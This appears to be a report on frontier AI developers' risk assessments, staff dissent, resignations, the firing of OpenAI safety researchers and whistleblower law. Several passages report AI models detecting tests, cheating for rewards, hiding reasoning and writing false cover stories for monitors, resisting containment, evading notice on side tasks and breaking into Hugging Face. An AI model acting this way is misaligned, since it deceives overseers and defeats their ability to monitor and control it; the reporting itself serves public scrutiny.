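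METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old rate, and the threshold was a doubling. Even after 11 weeks with the company's private data, METR couldn't tell from this measure whether the threshold had been crossed. People with less reason to favour Anthropic were wrong as well. METR's team hadn't expected such a large acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

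Haste made things worse at Anthropic, where staff who were short of time used Opus 4.6 to repair the software for testing Opus 4.6 itself. The company didn't think this had distorted the results, but warned that its teams might come to accept changes they didn't fully understand. In August it had Mythos 5 review part of its draft risk report. According to the review, one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair but published anyway, saying it would have addressed the point in more detail with more time.

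If measurement were the only problem, errors should make models look too dangerous about as often as too safe. Some errors did make a model look too dangerous. For example, Anthropic told METR that it had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to carry out a harmful side task without being noticed. But both mistakes in reporting the survey made the model look less capable, the February rating for biological weapons was too low, and the July models may have crossed a threshold that Anthropic thought they hadn't.

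Four of the five errors were reassuring, if the July threshold counts as one of the four. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would be reassuring 19% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. Reviewers also look harder for hidden danger than for needless alarm, which would produce a similar pattern even if the company had no bias.

The errors also probably had different causes. The missing filters look like an oversight, because the February report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms at all. The follow-up to the survey looks more like motivated reasoning, since Anthropic checked the answers that would have caused it trouble and not the convenient ones. Some of the answers it checked really were inconsistent, but Kunda's work suggests that having a sensible reason for each check doesn't rule out bias.

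Changes to the thresholds are harder to blame on measurement, because the company decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. According to The Next Web, it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but don't meet the new definition. The old wording was so vague that a good textbook might have met it. But the company changed it when its models may already have met it, and avoided having to declare that they had.

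A change of this kind doesn't always affect the verdict. In February Anthropic also made it harder for a model to count as dangerous in a trial where experts used AI to plan laboratory work on a virus. The experts' plans previously had to average fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic lowered that limit to 1.8. Experts using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the model wouldn't have counted as dangerous under either limit.

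METR's suggestions for the staff survey would make bias easier to tell from honest error. It recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option for probabilities below 1% or a space to write in a percentage. Anthropic could also decide before the survey how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, which it didn't do in February, and follow up with either all respondents or none. Staff might still misjudge the model, but the company would be much less free to choose which of their answers to question.

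## What dissent inside AI companies has changed

Most outside checks come after a model's release. Staff can object before then, but it is hard to show that an objection changed what the company did. Leaders can publicly agree with critics or rewrite a policy without changing which models they train and release. When a company does hold a model back, it may have done so more because of a hacking incident than because of anything its employees said.

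The clearest case of staff changing a release is still OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Several much better-known protests had less definite results.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, didn't work there.

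Sutskever explained his part under oath in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 52-page memo to the independent directors, he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he admitted that he hadn't checked some second-hand claims with the people involved.

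The dispute was partly about safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to a 2025 account by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from a safety review, but the company's top lawyer then told her he had not said that. A law firm that investigated for the next board concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts could be right, since directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews have a safety problem even if they aren't worried about any particular product.

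OpenAI's directors replaced Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, one of the directors, signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats on the board.

Money may have influenced the staff. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. But many of them also admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it dismissed him. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

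In an earlier example, 20 testers could stop a release only if ten of them agreed to resign together. OpenAI's staff organised a similar joint threat to resign in a few days, but used it to defeat the board that had dismissed their chief executive. Anthropic's directors can also dismiss their chief executive, and they might face the same revolt if they tried.

### Jan Leike and the missing computers

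Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. The two had led a team studying how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was in a good position to know how much the team received, and Fortune reported that month that it had never received the promised share.

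Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into safety, security and preparing for more powerful models. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later in May, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member, and in September 2024 it made the committee independent of him.

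That changed how OpenAI supervised safety decisions, but it didn't give Leike's former colleagues the computing power he had asked for. It is also unclear how much of the change was due to him. The company was facing a scandal over departing employees' contracts at the time and had just begun to train its next major model, so it had other reasons to reassure people.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI over safety, and their company became OpenAI's strongest competitor. A worried researcher who resigns can therefore take their skills to a more careful company while adding to the competition that makes all AI companies hurry.

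### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News, she argued that users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and careers, and that a business selling advertising built on this archive would have a reason to influence users in ways nobody yet understood. She compared this to Facebook's pursuit of engagement. OpenAI didn't answer Scripps News' questions.

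Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make the organisation's values govern its actions. As head of a safety team he probably knew of specific examples, but his letter gave none, so outsiders couldn't check his claims and Anthropic had no specific complaint to answer.

Neither resignation visibly changed a policy or a release. Later that month Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which a worried safety researcher would likely have opposed, although the company had probably been working on its new policy for some time. Hitzig's objection to advertising also shows that staff who leave "over safety" can have very different concerns. Advertising can harm users even when a model is perfectly controllable, so her resignation is not evidence about whether OpenAI had misjudged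 a model's ability to hack or deceive.

### A letter that executives signed

In July 2026, employees of several developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had a way to slow them all at once. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

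The letter asked only for preparation, which let people sign even if they thought it was too early to act, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. News outlets often described it as a call to slow down. The number of signatures rose from 1,171 in one version of the page to 1,386, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026).

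Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed, and both companies endorsed it, so this was hardly a revolt against management. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, also quotes Altman as saying that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Meta declined to comment.

These were changes in what companies said, and the letter doesn't fully explain even those. OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Altman linked his remark to that incident. Anthropic had called for a slowdown in early June, before either event. The letter also put no obligation on the companies, because it asked the government to act. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since moved to another developer, wrote beside his signature that he wanted companies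 to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

The letter's main achievement may have been to let worried employees find each other. Solomon Asch's experiments suggest that people are much more willing to contradict a group when they have one visible ally, and anyone with doubts could see more than a thousand names on the letter. Schulman thought it helped to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. If so, it made later protests easier, although it didn't change any decision itself.

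### What Jacob Coxon said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He explained his decision in seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the posts had 169 million views within a week, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation.

Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but he accused them of different failings. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes his claim that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

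The whistleblower had worked at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview described in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. His evidence was mostly about how his colleagues thought and how the models behaved. For instance, he said that models now routinely detected when someone was testing them. He didn't claim to have uncovered a broken rule or a hidden test result.

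Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months, so Coxon left two months too early to keep any. He told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. He kept shares in OpenAI, which could give him a reason to hurt Anthropic. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and an industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce the value of those shares.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports Coxon's view that no company, including his employer, could build superhuman AI responsibly, however earnest its safety work, unless governments intervened or the industry slowed down together. In a post included in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, he wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

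### Agreement from above

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was talking about future systems and thought the risk from existing models was low. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reports that when CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to his follow-up post about existing models.

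His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees at AI developers were generally more concerned than junior ones, unlike in the imaginary company described earlier, which promoted its most optimistic engineers. Marks's remark is only one person's impression, but it suggests that executives' failure to slow down may have more to do with competition than with ignorance of the danger. Marks blamed both commercial incentives and the belief that other developers were less responsible.

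On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to the first step of a three-step plan, which is to give outside evaluators permanent access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. Amodei said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible developer and was criticising the industry as a whole. Coxon may well have said so when he left, and that would be compatible with his public statement that neither company was acting responsibly, but Amodei's summary leaves that statement out.

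The promise of access for evaluators was a change of policy that came soon after Coxon's posts, but leaders had been moving in this direction for months. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) lists Anthropic's call in June, Altman's remark in July and the letter that Amodei signed. VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that OpenAI's leaders had issued their own warnings days before Coxon did. Anthropic had also recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

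Amodei had commercial reasons to speak too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its stock market listing when he proposed to slow everyone down. The writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, gives three reasons why the timing suited Amodei: Coxon had made the public receptive, the summer's break-ins had made the danger concrete, and two American companies were so far ahead that they could slow down without losing the lead.

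Coxon probably had more effect on when Amodei published than on what he believed. A commitment to give outsiders permanent, employee-level access is hard to agree on in four days, so Anthropic may already have been discussing it. No company named a model that the plan would delay.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Coxon's resignation had a clearer effect on employees. The Irish Times reports that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were accepted safety standards.

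Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition, which had begun as an informal project, aimed to secure stronger safeguards and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people considering leaving to also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

This is close to Albert Hirschman's idea that people who might leave have more influence when they speak up. An organisation that covers several companies could also solve a problem for lone objectors, who are asking their employer to fall behind when they demand a pause. Employees who make that demand at four developers are asking for something closer to a joint slowdown. But two people told the New York Times that companies feared breaking competition law if they agreed among themselves to stop. Nothing public yet shows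 that the coalition has changed a policy or delayed a model.

### David Robinson's nuclear power plants

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in early October 2026 that he had resigned. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes Robinson's essay for The Atlantic. He thought his former colleagues were capable people who tried to make good choices. But he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this method no longer worked because the models had become too capable. He pointed to the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during tests.

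He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

Backup barriers make total failure much less likely if they fail independently. If each barrier fails one time in 20, three will all fail together only once in 8,000 times. OpenAI had too few backups in its incident of 20 September, when the network filter and the automatic stop both failed.

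The comparison with nuclear plants is imperfect, however, because an AI agent, unlike a reactor's cooling water, may search for flaws in every barrier around it. An agent clever enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the others, so the chance of all three failing may be much higher than 1 in 8,000. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands large AI models. And nuclear regulation hasn't solved the problem of dissent, as the fears of the NRC's own staff show.

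OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Some of this resembles what Robinson wanted, but OpenAI had begun the work during its September pause, before his essay appeared. He had also left in the same week that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is compatible with his criticism, because calling off one release after a model has misbehaved is still trial and error, and he wanted a process that would prevent the error.

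### Researchers who are hard to replace

Curi (2026) makes the strongest claim for employees' power in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, arguing that a small group of elite researchers now shapes company policy and can frustrate executives' plans. Very few people can do these researchers' work, and competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep such people.

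A company that loses one of a few dozen leading researchers may not find a replacement, which removes one of the obstacles to protest described earlier. But this scarcity gives bargaining power mainly to people who make models more capable, not necessarily to those who judge whether the models are safe. Researchers with enormous pay packages also have the largest stakes in the company's success.

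Employees have forced a company to change course before. Andrias recounts in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that Google's staff campaigned in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and that Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract. Google could give up a single contract without asking its competitors to do the same, but a company that stops training new models gives up much more.

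It is harder to tell how much internal dissent changed OpenAI's position on state laws. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Its spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's policy positions ultimately came from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast that technology was advancing.

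These explanations are hard to separate because researchers are usually the first to see what the technology can do. A frightening test result might persuade an executive directly, or it might alarm researchers who then persuade the executive. Another explanation is political. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a public backlash and to scrutiny of the summer's incidents. Once some regulation looked inevitable, a company could do better by shaping the rules than by opposing all of them.

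Still, people with opposite interests agree that the researchers matter. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source had no obvious reason to flatter them, although blaming staff for a position the executives had chosen might have been convenient.

Greg Brockman's political donation is better evidence of their power, because technical progress is less likely to explain what he did. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to the pro-AI election fund Leading the Future and pledged another $25 million. Some staff were already uncomfortable with the couple's political donations in February 2026, according to WIRED reporting cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Brockman replied then that the company had never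 had complete consensus, and he left the pledge in place.

By the end of September he had changed his mind. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes his internal message, in which he said that the fund "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction "for people here". This is unusually direct evidence that employees influenced an executive's decision, because he gave them as a reason. But he also mentioned the company's reputation, and outside opponents had been attacking the fund for months. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who had campaigned to make the fund's money politically toxic, credited that campaign with the change.

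Because the donation was personal, the withdrawal cost OpenAI nothing and saved Brockman $25 million. Leading the Future kept the first gift. In October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races and still opposed rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Researchers can therefore probably put enough pressure on an executive to make them drop an unpopular political position. There is less evidence that their bargaining power can stop a training run. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model in the summer and autumn of 2026, but all three decisions followed security incidents or worrying behaviour by models, which could have persuaded executives even if researchers had been easy to replace. The company was also willing to dismiss employees, and fired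 three on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Unnamed staff and unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

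They said that some models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that reinforcement learning had made models better at cheating to earn rewards. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is right, it weakens one of developers' main ways of checking whether a model is safe.

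The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted to stop training new models, and some supported keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

The report names none of these people and doesn't specify how many of them worked for either company, or how many employees "many" means. People who talk to a reporter about danger are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so two dozen of them can't show what a typical employee thinks. But anonymous sources gain no fame from a warning, and they risk their jobs by giving one. Their claims about deceptive models also fit what METR and the developers have published about models that recognise tests and cheat on hard tasks. Their claims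 about executives' motives are much harder to check, and International Business Times UK notes that the report includes no response from executives to those claims.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to Infobae, the company had written six days earlier that it now held models back when it needed more time, as it had with GPT-6.1 Astra, and that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI had therefore changed its policy and applied the change to at least one release. It did so before the article appeared, so the publicity can't have caused the change, although the same employees may have argued for it internally.

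Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the company's delay in pretraining a recent model. Dissenters have found decisions about training the hardest to influence. Anthropic didn't say whether employees had asked for the delay, so the summer's break-ins may have contributed more to it than anyone's objections did.

The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good objection to keeping the strongest models in-house. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and an unreleased model can still help its developer build a more powerful one. Outsiders would also lose the months of public use that helped METR judge Claude Opus 4.6, and would depend even more on employees to tell them when something was wrong.

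## Can employees dissent without losing their jobs or money?

Employees are more likely to report a danger if they won't lose their jobs or savings for doing so. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and criticised it risked losing shares they had already earned.

### The threat to vested shares

People who leave a company normally lose only their unvested equity. But OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and its documents allowed it to cancel even the vested equity of anyone who refused. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Sam Altman that departing staff who criticised OpenAI would lose all their vested equity.

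The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Few former employees criticised OpenAI, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the others were content or had signed it. OpenAI could also put pressure on people by leaving them out of share sales. Its shares didn't trade on an exchange, so staff could usually sell only when the company organised a sale.

OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat could work even if the company never acted on it. Daniel Kokotajlo had about $2 million at stake. If he had thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat, refusing to sign would still have had an expected cost of $200,000.

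Kokotajlo said he had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the terms on 17 May 2024. Altman replied that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and had his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

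Within a week of Piper's report, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* notes that OpenAI did so only after some pushback.

According to Whistleblower Network News, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained that July to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Five senators also wrote to the company, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office. They pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and asked whether it did the same itself.

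### Four demands

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2024 letter from 13 current and former employees, asked for an anonymous channel. It also argued that developers have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that employees are among the few people who can hold them to account (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024; reprinted in full by VentureBeat). Six of the signatories stayed anonymous, according to The Verge.

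Developers have met some of the letter's four demands, and new laws have met others in part.

| Demand | What has changed |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned money because of it | OpenAI released most former staff from their agreements. California bans contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline, California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, and the EU's AI Office takes anonymous reports. None of these leads to an independent expert body. |
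| Let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they keep trade secrets | Many now do. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026, and Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon. American law gives them little protection. |
| Don't punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | American law doesn't guarantee this. EU law protects some public disclosures, but only about breaches of the law. |

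The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. The signatories tried to limit it by saying that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which became public on 1 October 2026, raised the question of whether staff could rely on these changes. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes Wang as a leader of OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and credits her with coining the term "pacing".

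Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what came before. That summer, people at several developers discussed new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

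Korbak also disagreed with managers over METR's investigation. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to stop outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help with the investigation, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate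 meetings at the same time and fired them.

The three each say the company gave them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni recalls being told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

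Wang says the company fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to it for recruiting, and says she asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. Korbak believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026).

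OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), and told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. In a statement of 9 October, OpenAI cited a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

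The researchers had sent their letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI and published it on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to keep its models' reasoning readable and to let its safety staff talk openly with outsiders. OpenAI's research leaders said they strongly agreed with these recommendations, which were easy to agree with because none would have required the company to explain the dismissals.

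The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Their other main fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to check. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. People who have just lost a job after a dispute tend to hear from sympathetic colleagues, so these accounts may not be representative, but the other colleagues may be silent because they are afraid.

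### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have ignored if it had liked their opinions.

OpenAI holds most of the evidence. It could name the rule each person broke, with the date and the information involved. Its messages would show whether it had authorised Balesni to share his proposal with Greenblatt, and its technical support records should show whether Wang had asked for access to the executive's email to be removed. If the investigators copied the Signal chats before the messages disappeared, the copies would show whether the researchers had revealed any secrets. The managers' messages would show when they first considered dismissing the three, and whether they mentioned the researchers' criticism.

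A comparison with other staff would also help. Suppose 30 employees had broken the same rule, and six of them had criticised the company's safety decisions. If OpenAI had chosen three of the 30 at random to dismiss, the chance that all three would be critics would be about 0.5%. Dismissing three critics and nobody else would therefore suggest retaliation, unless their breaches were more serious. They might be, since people who work closely with outside assessors have more opportunities to reveal something important.

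An earlier dispute ended without this kind of evidence. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking information. He said he had only followed the company's normal practice when he discussed safety ideas with outside researchers. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *OpenAI #8* that several dozen former colleagues supported this claim. If they were right, staff had good reason to think such conversations were acceptable.

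On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions about the 2026 dismissals, including what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They asked for a reply by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No reply appears to be public. California's attorney general has more power to demand documents, but his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas about security incidents with little beyond public material.

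OpenAI says it keeps individual employment matters private, as most employers do. Privacy is a weaker reason for silence when the people concerned have asked for details. Balesni has invited the company to write to him directly. OpenAI could give each of the three a written explanation without publishing anything.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, the 2025 law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, also gives some of their staff whistleblower protection. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on an older labour law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it will have no effect unless Congress passes it.

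| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow safety employee with authority to deal with the problem | A lawsuit, in which a court can block retaliation and award legal fees |
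| EU directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, or the public if those fail or the danger is imminent | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay and, for deliberate retaliation, punitive damages |
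| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security flaw, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | A manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 makes it easier for an employee to win a retaliation lawsuit. The employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

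None of the American laws in the table protects someone who takes a concern to METR, Redwood Research or a newspaper. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He adds that this doesn't make the dismissals right.

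The three researchers might therefore have a better case if they relied on what they told people inside OpenAI. If Korbak's warnings to managers led to his dismissal, SB 53 could protect him even though his conversations with Greenblatt were not protected. He would need to show that the warnings described a specific and substantial danger. A general worry that future models will be harder to monitor might not be enough.

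### A lawful release that looks dangerous

Suppose a tester at a Californian developer believes a new model could help an amateur make a deadly virus. The company has followed its framework, published everything the law requires and decided the safeguards are good enough. The tester thinks the release has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people.

The Right to Warn letter raised the concern that employees who reported AI's risks would have no protection, because whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts and few laws dealt with those risks. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, replied in Whistleblower Network News that some state laws already covered such concerns. SB 53 has since helped by protecting safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

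SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The tester's imagined attack meets both conditions, but a court might still have to decide whether a 2% chance makes the danger "substantial".

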